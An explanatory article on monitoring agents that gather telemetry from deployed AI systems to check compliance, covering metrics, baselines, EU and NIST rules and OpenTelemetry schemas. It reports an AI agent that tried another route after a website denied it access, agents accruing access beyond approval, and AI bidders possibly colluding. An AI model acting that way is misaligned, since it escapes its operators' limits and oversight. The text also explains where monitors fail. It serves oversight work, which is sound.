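# Monitoring agents that gather statistics from deployed AI systems to check compliance

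## What is a monitoring agent, and what does it collect?

A monitoring agent is software that collects records from AI systems in use, computes statistics on them, and reports or acts when the statistics point to a breach of a law, a contract or the operator's own policy. The monitored system may be a model on its own, an application that uses a model, or an AI agent that carries out tasks with little supervision. These systems now answer customers, write code and place orders in volumes too large for human staff to read, so operators use monitoring agents to at least compile the statistics.

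A monitoring agent collects records, computes statistics from them and checks those statistics against a rule. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent refund up to $50 on its own but requires a person to approve anything larger. The monitoring agent collects a record of every refund, with its amount and any approval. It then computes a figure, such as the share of refunds above $50 that have no approval, and compares it with the rule. This rule allows no exceptions, so one unapproved refund above $50 is a breach. If a policy sets no numerical limit, for example on how often refunds may fail, the monitoring agent can compare this week's figure with a baseline, which is the distribution of the same statistic in normal operation. Many legal duties are much harder to turn into a number than a refund limit.

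### Two meanings of "agent"

The older meaning comes from network management. *A Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP)* (Case, Fedor and colleagues, 1990) places a small "management agent" on each device in a network. A management station elsewhere reads or changes variables on the device through this agent. The station does most of its monitoring by polling, which means requesting values at intervals. The agent sends only a few unprompted messages, which help determine when and where the station polls. Case and colleagues kept the agent simple because simple agents cost less to develop and because leaving the analysis to the station put the fewest restrictions on how sophisticated the analysis could become.

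The newer meaning appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from three US bodies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An agent in their sense receives information from its surroundings and acts on its own toward a goal that someone has specified. It typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools to act with, and it may contain several sub-agents. (The three agencies write "super intelligence agent" where most of the literature has "AI agent".)

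A monitoring agent can be a short script or a language model. A script can count unapproved refunds at almost no cost and will return the same count every time, but it can't tell whether a chat reply indirectly promised a refund. A language model often can, though it costs more to run and makes errors.

### What one task leaves behind

Suppose a customer writes to tell the retailer that an $84 kettle arrived broken. The table below lists the records that the customer-service agent might leave while handling the complaint. The figures are invented. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

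| Seconds | What happens | Recorded detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Customer's message arrives | Text, conversation ID |
| 0.2 | Model call: agent decides to look up the order | 1,800 tokens in, 60 out |
| 2.1 | Agent calls the order-lookup tool | Success, 0.3 seconds |
| 2.4 | Model call: agent decides to refund | 1,950 in, 50 out |
| 4.0 | Agent calls the refund tool for $84 | Denial: above $50 limit |
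| 4.1 | Model call: agent decides to try again | 2,050 in, 50 out |
| 5.6 | Agent repeats the refund call | Denial: above $50 limit |
| 5.7 | Model call: agent decides to seek approval | 2,150 in, 90 out |
| 7.9 | Agent sends a message to an approvals agent | Sender, recipient, text |
| 31.0 | Approvals agent answers "approved" | Sender, recipient, text |
| 31.1 | Model call: agent decides to refund | 2,300 in, 50 out |
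| 32.7 | Agent calls the refund tool for $84 | Success, 0.6 seconds |
| 33.3 | Model call: agent drafts a reply | 2,400 in, 120 out |
| 36.2 | Reply goes to the customer | Text |

Telemetry is all the data that a running system emits about itself. Each row of the table is an event, a record of one act. The most widely shared vocabulary for such records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for them. Its *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message from a service or component, and its *Signals* lists an event as a specific type of log. A single log entry is limited evidence because it can leave out what happened before and after. The entry for the denial at 4.0 seconds, for example, does not show which customer's request led to it, or that the refund later went through.

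A trace supplies that context by linking the events of one task in order, from request to result. The whole table is a single trace. A trace consists of spans, each of which covers one unit of work, such as a tool call, with its timing and other details. A span can contain further spans for the steps inside it.

A metric is a number that summarises many records over a period, such as denials per hour or average tokens per task. The kettle task used six model calls, 12,650 input tokens and 420 output tokens, and had two denials in four tool calls. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, it cost about three cents. Metrics take little storage and are easy to compare with a baseline, but they leave out detail. Nobody could trace a total of 212 denials in a day back to the kettle task.

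The trace also doesn't show whether a person gave the approval that the policy requires. The "approved" at 31.0 seconds came from the approvals agent, another AI agent, which may have passed on a person's decision or decided by itself. Only that agent's own records can show which happened, and only if something links them to the kettle. This link is called lineage, the recorded path of an instruction or a piece of data from one agent to the next.

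Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts the telemetry from its agent software in much the same way. Counters track tokens, cost, sessions and tool decisions. Log events record each prompt, model request, error and tool result. Traces, still a beta feature, cover each interaction, including its model requests and tool calls.

A monitoring agent has to record the reason for each denied tool call as well as the number of denials. According to Anthropic's documentation, Cowork, another of the company's agent products, denies a tool call when the automatic check on that call cannot run or finish. A jump in denials may therefore mean that agents are attempting forbidden actions or only that the checking service is down, and a count alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

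### Outputs and operations

Output metrics describe what a system produced. Examples are the share of replies that promise a refund and the share that reveal another customer's address. Operational metrics describe how the system ran, and include response times, token use, cost, errors, retries and denials. They are easier to obtain because the software produces most of them automatically. But an AI agent can respond quickly, stay within budget and produce no errors while telling customers things that the retailer's policy forbids.

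Compliance rules often concern an AI system's outputs, but standard formats may not record them by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still a draft in development, sets out what software should record when someone invokes an AI agent. The type of operation and the model's provider are mandatory. Identifiers for the agent and the conversation are mandatory when available, as is the type of any error that ended the operation. Token counts are "recommended", while the text of the messages and the operator's instructions to the model are "opt-in". An operator who keeps the defaults can therefore learn that the agent used 12,650 tokens on the kettle, but not what it told the customer. Leaving out the text may be reasonable for privacy, but it makes it hard to check what an agent promises.

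A monitoring agent can check some rules without reading any message text. For example, the conventions have separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, so the agent needs only these fields to check a rule such as "use only approved model versions".

Conventional security monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may also miss unauthorised actions by AI agents and changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a trade-press account of a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. The workshop's recommendations included collecting telemetry on the agent's reasoning.

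### NIST's account of monitoring

The fullest attempt so far to map the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not. It covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out broader measurements such as economic trends or the spread of AI models.

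This definition is broad enough to include a one-off field study with human interviewers or a customer survey. Monitoring agents do the automated part of this work. Rao and colleagues divide all of it, automated or not, into six categories. The right-hand column illustrates each category using the refund agent; these examples are not NIST's.

| Category | NIST's question | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
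| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of complaints it resolves correctly |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response time, outages |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand its decisions |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to trick it into paying out |
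| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Refunds above $50 without a person's approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on shoppers or jobs at large |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A denied refund call is formally an operational record, but it may be the best available evidence about compliance or security.

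NIST staff built the list from published papers and workshop discussions. They began with 23 papers, drafted a set of categories, and had three language models propose categories for comparison. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside specialists and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. The literature review meanwhile grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into categories, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. Rao and colleagues report more than 250 attendees in total, but their counts for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations from attendees come from notes.

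Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention than the other categories in both the workshops and the papers. Workshop attendees talked relatively more about human factors, while the papers covered security relatively more. These counts show what people chose to discuss up to mid-2025, not how much monitoring anyone carries out. Operational monitoring may attract few comments because software companies have practised it for decades.

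That excuse does not apply to compliance monitoring. Attendees told NIST that many organisations do not monitor for violations of their terms of service. For functionality, people mostly wanted better methods for measuring targets they could already name, but for compliance they were less sure what to measure.

### How much a monitor catches

Five quantities describe how well a monitoring agent finds breaches. Suppose the retailer's agents handle 10,000 refund tasks in a month and break the approval rule in 100 of them, with the breaches spread evenly.

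- Coverage is the share of relevant activity whose records reach the monitor at all; at 80 percent, the monitor receives 8,000 tasks, with 80 of the breaches among them.
- The sampling rate is the share of those records that the monitor keeps or examines; at 25 percent, that leaves 2,000 tasks and 20 breaches.
- Sensitivity, which some authors call recall, is the share of true breaches among the examined records that the monitor flags; at 90 percent, it flags 18.
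- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent records that the monitor flags; at 1 percent of 1,980 innocent tasks, that makes about 20 false alarms.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true breaches; here it is 18 out of 38, or 47 percent.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this monitor as 90 percent sensitive with a 1 percent false-positive rate, even though it detects 18 of the 100 breaches and more than half of its alarms are false.

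### Behaviour that no single system's records show

Each breach described so far can be found in a single system's records. Others appear only when someone compares several systems. For example, a city might buy road repairs each month from the lowest bidder among three contractors, each of which lets an AI agent set its bid. The city's engineer estimates that a fair price is $100,000.

| Month | Contractor A | Contractor B | Contractor C | Winner |
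|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $98,000 | $104,000 | $107,000 | A |
| 2 | $106,000 | $97,000 | $103,000 | B |
| 3 | $105,000 | $108,000 | $99,000 | C |

Every bid lies within 8 percent of the engineer's figure. A monitoring agent at any one contractor would receive three sensible bids and have nothing to flag. If the rotation continues for a year, each contractor wins exactly every third month. To judge whether that is suspicious, an analyst needs a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the systems acted independently. If each contractor had an equal and independent chance every month, a perfect twelve-month rotation would occur about once in 89,000 years. The analyst can make a similar judgement from the bids themselves with a permutation test, which shuffles the months attached to each contractor's bids many times and counts how often such a regular pattern appears by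 chance.

Even a clear result would not prove wrongdoing. A contractor that has just won a job may sensibly bid higher the next month because its crews are busy, which also rotates the work among the contractors. Behaviour is coordinated when the actions of several systems depend on one another beyond what shared tasks, schedules or models explain, and busy crews could be a similarly ordinary explanation. Collusion is coordinated behaviour toward an end that the operator or the rules do not permit. An analyst looking for either must compare all three contractors' bids, and in this example only the city has them all.

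## How does a compliance rule become something a monitor can measure?

Compliance rules are sentences, but a monitoring agent works with records and numbers, so somebody has to decide which records count as evidence of compliance and which figure would show a breach. Lawmakers have so far left most of that decision to companies. Legal rules for AI systems cover record-keeping and monitoring in some detail but name almost no statistics.

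### Duties to record and monitor

The most detailed duties come from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. They cover "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety-related AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I) and AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III). The "provider" develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the "deployer" uses it.

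| Article | Duty | Who | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Monitor the system as the provider's instructions direct, and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
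| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Provider | August 2026 |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider | August 2026 |

All five articles are binding law, but they start to apply on different dates. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Articles 72 and 73 belong to a later chapter and kept the general start date of 2 August 2026. But they can have little effect before December 2027, because they concern only high-risk systems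 and the article that defines those systems was also postponed.

Systems that reach the market before the new dates will also be exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. One unit lawfully on the market is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Operators of AI agents often replace the underlying model, so an agent's exemption will often depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

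None of the five articles sets a statistic or a threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines post-market monitoring as all the activities by which providers collect and review experience from a system's use to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. It also defines serious incidents, which can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A monitoring agent can count failed tool calls, but it cannot tell from telemetry alone whether a recruitment system has infringed someone's rights.

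The Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The European Union justified the change as giving providers the flexibility to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The change will also make different providers' figures harder to compare.

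The Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, will supervise compliance for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order the company to give it access to the system and to keep the data and documents needed to check compliance, which could include logs that the company would otherwise delete.

The Australian Government has a technical standard for its own agencies. *Monitor* introduces statements 37 to 39 of that standard, which cover the stage after deployment, and describes effective monitoring as continuous performance evaluation, anomaly detection, intervention and incident response. In an addendum on AI agents, the government writes that agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and their interaction with their environment. Agencies "should" also set up a "control tower", a central layer that shows which agents are running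 and their risks, costs and compliance.

The addendum's examples are much closer to telemetry than anything in the AI Act. They include the sequence of actions, errors from failed tool calls, token use and an agent's adherence to its permissions, but the addendum introduces them all with "this may include". The addendum is a technical standard, not a statute, and its statement on monitoring sets no penalty for an agency that ignores a "must". Any legal force would have to come from another instrument.

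The retailer's refund agent from the previous section would probably fall outside all of these rules. It works for a private company, and handling complaints about kettles is unlikely to count as high-risk. Its $50 limit is company policy, and the company alone decides how to measure compliance with it.

### Deciding what to measure

This gap in the rules fits Rao and colleagues' finding that people are uncertain what to measure in compliance monitoring. The evidence for that finding is limited, because besides the neglected terms-of-service violations they list only one specific compliance problem, which is that policy is complex, changes often and differs between countries. But similar complaints appear elsewhere in their report. One attendee objected that a common monitoring platform isn't possible because every use case has its own logic for generating metrics. Attendees also raised the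 "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be. Tracking only response times would be an example.

Even the retailer's short rule, that refunds above $50 need a person's approval, leaves several questions open. Does the limit apply to each payment or to each order? Can one approval cover several refunds? What in the record proves that the approver was a person? Does an approval count if it arrives after the payment? Whether the $84 kettle refund was a breach depends on the third question, because the "approved" in that trace came from another AI agent.

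Rules also differ in the evidence they need. The table sorts them into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | Example | Evidence needed | What the monitor computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | No reply may reveal another customer's address | One reply and its recipient | Number of offending replies |
| Path | Payment data may not go to an outside address | Linked records of the read and the later message | Number of traces with both steps in that order |
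| Rate | Fewer than 2 percent of refunds may fail | All refunds in a period, or a fair sample | Share that failed |
| Population | Bidders may not agree on prices | Many rounds of bids from every bidder | Dependence beyond a null model |

Single-event rules are the simplest, but even a rule like "no personal data in an output" requires the monitor to check who received the text as well as what it contained, because a reply that repeats a customer's own address to that customer is harmless.

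The refund rule is a path rule rather than a single-event rule, because the payment record alone cannot show whether an approval came first. A monitor has to link the payment to its approval, and when several agents take part, it also needs lineage.

With a rate rule, no single failure is a breach, and the failure rate in a batch can differ from the long-run rate by chance. If 2 percent of an agent's refunds fail in the long run, about 32 percent of batches of 100 refunds will still contain three or more failures. An operator who treats every such batch as evidence that the failure rate has risen will often investigate when nothing has changed.

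Population rules, such as the ban on agreements among the road contractors, are beyond any monitor that watches only one bidder.

### Policies on paths

Ordinary access controls cannot express most path rules. An agent may have permission to read payment data and permission to send email, and the control approves each action separately without considering what came before. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for rules of this kind. They write each policy as a function:

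π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number between 0 and 1

The number is the probability that the agent's next action would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- P is the partial path, meaning the steps that the agent has completed so far, each with its type, input and output.
- s\* is the action that the agent proposes to take next. Its type and input are known, but it has no output yet.
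- Σ is the organisation's shared state, which holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read which categories of data.

Access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Kaptein and colleagues do not count instructions in a prompt as a case, because the instructions make some paths less likely without evaluating any of them.

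One of the eight example policies in the paper concerns data leaks. Each data source has a sensitivity level, say from 0 to 4. When an agent proposes to send something outside the organisation, the score is the highest level the agent has accessed divided by the maximum level. If the refund agent has read stored card details at level 3 and then proposes an email to a courier, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. If it had read nothing sensitive, the same email would score 0. The monitor can carry forward a few values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether an approval has occurred, and the number of steps, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path at each step.

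This policy infers a leak from the sequence of events without checking the message's content, so an email containing only a parcel number would also score 0.75. The approval policy also relies on the sequence of events. As Kaptein and colleagues define it, a high-risk agent's external action violates the policy if no human-approval step appears earlier in the path. An approval for something else would satisfy that test, so a retailer would have to add a check that the approval named the same order and amount.

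Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same score. An auditor can then reproduce a decision from the log. A language model that checks whether a reply contains personal data does not meet this requirement, because it may give a different answer on a second run. Kaptein and colleagues therefore record the model's answer as another step in the path, and a deterministic policy can use that recorded answer as an input.

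When several policies apply to one action, the framework combines them as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

and interprets v as the probability that the action violates at least one. Ten policies that each score 0.05 give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, so a set of mild concerns can add up to a blocked action. The formula is also correct only if the policies' violations are independent. Two policies that score 0.5 because of the same outgoing email combine to 0.75, even if they are measuring a single risk twice. Kaptein and colleagues list the interaction of large policy sets among their open problems, and recommend running a new policy in a flag-only mode before letting it block anything.

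A more basic difficulty is that the scores are not yet probabilities. The paper contains no experiments. It describes software from Kyvvu, a company with which two of its three authors are affiliated, but that software treats the scores as indicators of severity. Nobody has shown that three in four actions with a score of 0.75 are violations. Testing that would require many traces that people had already labelled for violations, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that such traces do not exist at the necessary scale. This matters less for yes-or-no policies, because checking whether an order was approved needs no calibration. Kaptein and colleagues think most rules that organisations care about are of this type.

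The framework covers path rules well and single-event rules trivially. It can also express some population rules inside one organisation, such as a barrier between advisers who know about a pending deal and traders who must not. It does not extend to agents in different companies, such as the road contractors. It also does not settle how to detect gradual drift in an agent's behaviour when every step scores below the threshold for intervention. Kaptein and colleagues suggest tracking the distribution of scores over many tasks, but that requires a baseline and a decision about how much drift is too much.

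### Statistics for a single system

The simplest statistics are the refusal rate, which is the share of requests the model declines, and the error rate, which is the share of tasks or tool calls that fail. Both are ambiguous on their own. For example, refusals may rise because users have started to make forbidden requests or because an update has made the model more cautious, so the monitoring agent should keep a separate count for each reason, as with denied tool calls.

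The mix of tools is often more informative. Suppose the refund agent's calls are normally 60 percent order lookups, 15 percent refunds, 20 percent messages and 5 percent web searches. This week, lookups fall to 50 percent and web searches rise to 15 percent. A common measure of this change is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences: (10 + 0 + 0 + 10) / 2 = 10 percentage points. This means 10 percent of the calls would have to go to a different tool to restore the usual mix.

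The same arithmetic works for outputs once a person or a classifier has sorted them into types, such as replies that grant a refund, refuse one or pass the customer to a member of staff. Rao and colleagues note that correct labels for a deployed system's outputs often arrive late, cost too much or never exist. A distance between two distributions can be computed without those labels, but it measures only how much the outputs have changed, not whether the change is harmful or useful.

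Small samples also produce distances by chance. Even if the tool mix has not changed, a week with 1,000 independent calls will differ from the long-run mix by about 1.8 points on average, and a week with 100 calls by about 6 points. A 10-point distance is therefore strong evidence of a change in a week with 1,000 calls, but much weaker evidence in a week with 100.

Another useful statistic is the number of sessions in which an agent is blocked and then tries another route. In an October 2026 interview with The Indian Express, Chetan Arora of Monash University, who works on software systems and cybersecurity, recommended watching for this. He was commenting on an OpenAI agent tasked with summarising public data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Arora argued that the monitoring system should have treated this as a red flag,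 not as "routine background noise".

The kettle task shows why the definition needs care. After the first denial, the refund agent retried the same call rather than trying another route. After the second, it wrote to the approvals agent, and the refund then went through. A rule that counts any success after a denial would flag this, even though the policy requires the agent to ask for approval. The monitor therefore needs a list of permitted responses to a denial so that it doesn't count them as violations.

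Growth in the range of resources that an agent uses is harder to notice. Arora described agents that gain tools and access bit by bit, with no single large change, until they do far more than anyone approved. A monitoring agent can measure this by counting the distinct databases, websites and tools that an agent has used and comparing the total with a fixed reference. Comparing it only with the previous month's total can miss gradual growth. An agent that starts with 20 resources and adds 10 percent each month never shows more than 10 percent monthly growth, but after a year it is using about 63.

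### Setting a baseline, and losing it

A baseline needs a reference period in which the system ran normally, with a stable model and instructions and a typical mix of tasks. The analyst removes known outages, records the mean and day-to-day spread of each statistic, and keeps separate figures for weekdays or types of task that differ. Somebody should also check a sample of the reference period for breaches, because if agents were already breaking a rule, the baseline will make the breaches look normal.

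The length of the baseline period also affects how precisely an operator can estimate the normal rate. Suppose an operator's agents run 1,000 sessions a day, and 2 percent of them, or 20 a day on average, include a retry after a denial. If sessions are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the typical daily spread, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4 sessions. The standard error of the mean would then be about 0.8 sessions for a 30-day baseline and about 2 for a five-day baseline. An operator with only five days of data could easily mistake a true mean of 22 for 20.

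A model update invalidates the baseline because the baseline describes the old model. The new model may search more often, refuse less or write longer replies without breaking any rule, and its measurements will all move further from the baseline at once. One attendee at NIST's workshops mentioned the strain of adapting to vendors' rapid releases. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or users can also invalidate the baseline, and so can the monitor itself. For example, if the monitor begins to block retries, data collected afterwards will reflect the blocking.

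Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a cryptographic hash of each agent's registered definition. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so a new hash would mark where the old baseline ends. This works for changes the operator makes, but it would probably not catch a provider that changes a model without changing its name. The operator can reduce that risk by using fixed model versions and recording which model answered each request.

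Before switching models, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same requests and compare them. After the switch it needs a new baseline, which can make bad behavior look normal. If the new model retries after denials in 25 sessions a day during its first month, 25 will count as normal in a baseline drawn from that month. The operator should therefore also keep limits that stay the same when the model changes, such as the 2 percent cap in a rate rule or the list of resources the agent may use.

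### Catching a small, lasting rise

Suppose there has been no update and the average count rises from 20 to 25 a day. The usual daily alarm is set three standard deviations above the original mean, at about 33. The count would now exceed 33 on only about 5 percent of days, so the alarm would take three weeks on average to sound. Over eight days, it would fail to sound about two times in three.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that are unremarkable on any one day. The method comes from industrial quality control. Each day the monitor subtracts the baseline mean and a small allowance from the count, then adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero so that a month of low counts cannot mask a later increase. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

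The allowance is normally half the rise that the operator wants to detect. For a rise of 5 that is 2.5, so each day's contribution is the count minus 22.5. With a threshold of 20, and invented counts that average 25 after the change, the calculation runs like this:

| Day | Sessions with a retry | Count minus 22.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last normal day | 19 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
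| 2 | 27 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 21 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 28 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 26 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.5 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 25 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 26 | 3.5 | 20.0: alarm |

No day comes near 33, but the total reaches the threshold on day eight. This is typical, since a mean of 25 adds 2.5 a day to the total, which therefore takes eight days to reach 20. By then, about 40 more sessions than usual have included a retry.

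The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, about one every two years compared with about one every 13 months for the daily limit. An operator who wants a faster warning can halve the threshold to 10, which cuts the delay to four or five days but increases false alarms to about one every two months.

These figures depend heavily on the baseline. If the true normal level is 22 and the operator has set it at 20, the CUSUM will raise a false alarm every six or seven weeks. The monitor also has to account for the number of sessions. At an unchanged rate of 2 percent, a busy week of 1,250 sessions produces 25 retries, which a monitor that looks only at the count will report as a change in behaviour. Sessions are often not independent. One broken website can cause denials in hundreds of them on the same day, so operators should use the spread they observe instead of the 4.4 from the formula.

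### The written limit of an agent's authority

Arora raised a more fundamental objection to monitoring in the same interview: "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." He means the boundary where an agent exceeds the authority it was given. He expects organisations to keep adding dashboards while their agents' limits stay vague, so that the dashboards check behaviour against an unwritten sense of what is good.

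Path policies have the same problem. One example policy from Kaptein and colleagues blocks any agent whose registered details lack a purpose, a risk class or an owner, but it checks only that the fields are present. An agent with the purpose "assist staff" would pass, and almost nothing it did afterwards could count as outside that purpose.

The objection overstates what detection requires. The CUSUM above needs a log of denials and a baseline, but no written account of what the agents may do. In the Medicare case, a monitor could have flagged the second attempt because it followed a denial. The monitor could not have established whether the agent had exceeded its authority, because the data were supposed to be public and the answer depends on whether the operator's instructions treated a denial by one route as a denial by all of them. Statistics can direct an investigator to a case like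 this, but deciding whether it is a breach requires a rule.

Vague limits also weaken detection. A denial occurs only where a restriction exists, so an agent with broad permissions meets few denials and has few chances to retry. Its retry count may be lower than a tightly restricted agent's, even if the two behave identically. Attendees at NIST's workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people are under pressure to improve it. A team that has to reduce its retry count could do so by granting its agents wider access.

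A written limit therefore has to be specific enough for a monitor to detect a breach, and "Handle customer complaints" is too vague. The retailer could write that the agent may read only order and delivery records, may refund up to $50 per order, must send larger refunds to a named member of staff, and must stop after a denial unless that person responds. If the agent then opened a payroll file, the monitor could report the breach immediately, without waiting for the number of resources the agent uses to drift from its baseline.

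## How is a monitoring agent built?

A monitoring agent works as a pipeline with six steps, which the retailer's $50 refund rule illustrates:

1. Instrumentation is the code that produces the records. When the refund agent calls the refund tool, this code writes down the time, the amount and the result.
2. An event schema sets the name and format of each field, so that "amount" has the same meaning in every agent's records.
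3. Transport and aggregation bring the records to one place and join those that belong together, such as a payment and its approval.
4. Evaluation applies a fixed rule, a statistic or a language model to the joined records. Here it checks whether a person's approval came before the payment.
5. The response is an alert to a member of staff or an intervention, such as holding the payment.
6. The audit store keeps the records and the decision in a form that an investigator can check later.

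A gap early in the pipeline limits every later step. If the instrumentation leaves out the approver's identity, no rule in step 4 can distinguish a person's approval from another AI agent's. Some uses also require speed. To hold a payment, the pipeline must complete the first five steps before the payment goes through, while a weekly count of unapproved refunds is less urgent.

### Where to collect the records

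Operators can collect records at four main points, and each leaves something out.

| Collection point | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | Prompts, model calls, tool calls and the links between them | Whatever the developer did not instrument; a faulty agent may also record false details |
| A gateway between agents and their models or tools | Every request that passes through, in one format | Steps inside the agent, and traffic that takes another route |
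| The tools | What happened in the end, such as a payment, whichever agent requested it | The conversation that led to the request |
| The network or operating system | Connections from any program, with addresses, times and volumes | Purposes and approvals, and often the text |

The payment service would have a reliable record of the $84 refund for the kettle but no information about the approvals agent. The refund agent's own code could record both if the developer had written it to do so.

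An operator can instrument a program without editing its source code, by configuring the instrumentation from outside. CNCF's *Telemetry that matters* (2026), a guide from the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, recommends this "zero-code" instrumentation for fast rollouts and for third-party software that the operator cannot change.

One method that requires no changes to the application's code uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool, which reached version 1.0.0 on 30 October according to OpenTelemetry (2026), runs outside the monitored process and works with any programming language without a restart. It can extract the content of calls to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These calls are normally encrypted by the time they reach the network connection, but TechTarget explains that the tool reads them one layer up, at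 the encryption library that the application uses. An ordinary network log of an encrypted exchange contains only the addresses, the timing and the amount of data.

Even with the text, the eBPF tool cannot automatically derive "business events", so OpenTelemetry's documentation advises developers to add their own instrumentation for them. A refund approval is one such event. The tool might capture the word "approved" in a message, but nothing in the network protocol marks it as an approval of a particular order by a particular person.

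A monitoring agent can find missing records by comparing data from two collection points. Suppose the agents' own records list 412 refunds on one day and the payment service lists 415. Three refunds have no agent record, and the monitoring agent can identify them by order number without reading any text.

### A shared vocabulary that is still a draft

The monitoring agent needs a common schema to join records from different agents and suppliers. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the main attempt at one. The fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* cover identifiers, token counts, an agent's version, the arguments and results of each tool call, and the score, label and explanation that an evaluator gives a response.

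The conventions have changed quickly. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), by the database company Greptime, version 1.38 added evaluation results. Version 1.39 added coverage of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens and multi-step workflows.

In June 2026, version 1.42.0 moved all of this into a separate repository. The working group can now publish changes without waiting for OpenTelemetry's main release cycle, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), and the old definitions remain only as pointers to the new location. On 21 August, the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The current version is therefore a draft without a release number, which makes it awkward to cite in a contract or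 an audit plan.

OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier of its naming conventions to keep that version as the default and offer the newest one as an option. Two AI agents in the same company may therefore record the same fact under different names. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a monitoring agent that looks only for the new name will find no provider in records that use the old one. If it treats an empty field as compliant, it will pass an AI agent that uses a forbidden provider.

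The provider field can also be wrong. Several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the instrumentation may record "openai" for a model that another company runs. OpenTelemetry suggests also using the model names and server address to help identify which system answered.

The published list has no fields for a person's approval, the country where data may go, or the agents that handled the data earlier. Operators who need these fields have to add them.

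### Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry

Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, add several of the missing fields and connect them to automatic enforcement. Their design, GAAT for short, represents each event as a tuple, an ordered list of six items:

e = (τ, aₛ, aᵣ, op, ctx, gov)

- τ is the time.
- aₛ and aᵣ are the sending and receiving agents.
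- op is the operation, such as a transfer of customer data.
- ctx is the operational context.
- gov holds the compliance details: the data's classification, jurisdiction, sensitivity and lineage, and whether the system has verified the record (true, false or unknown).

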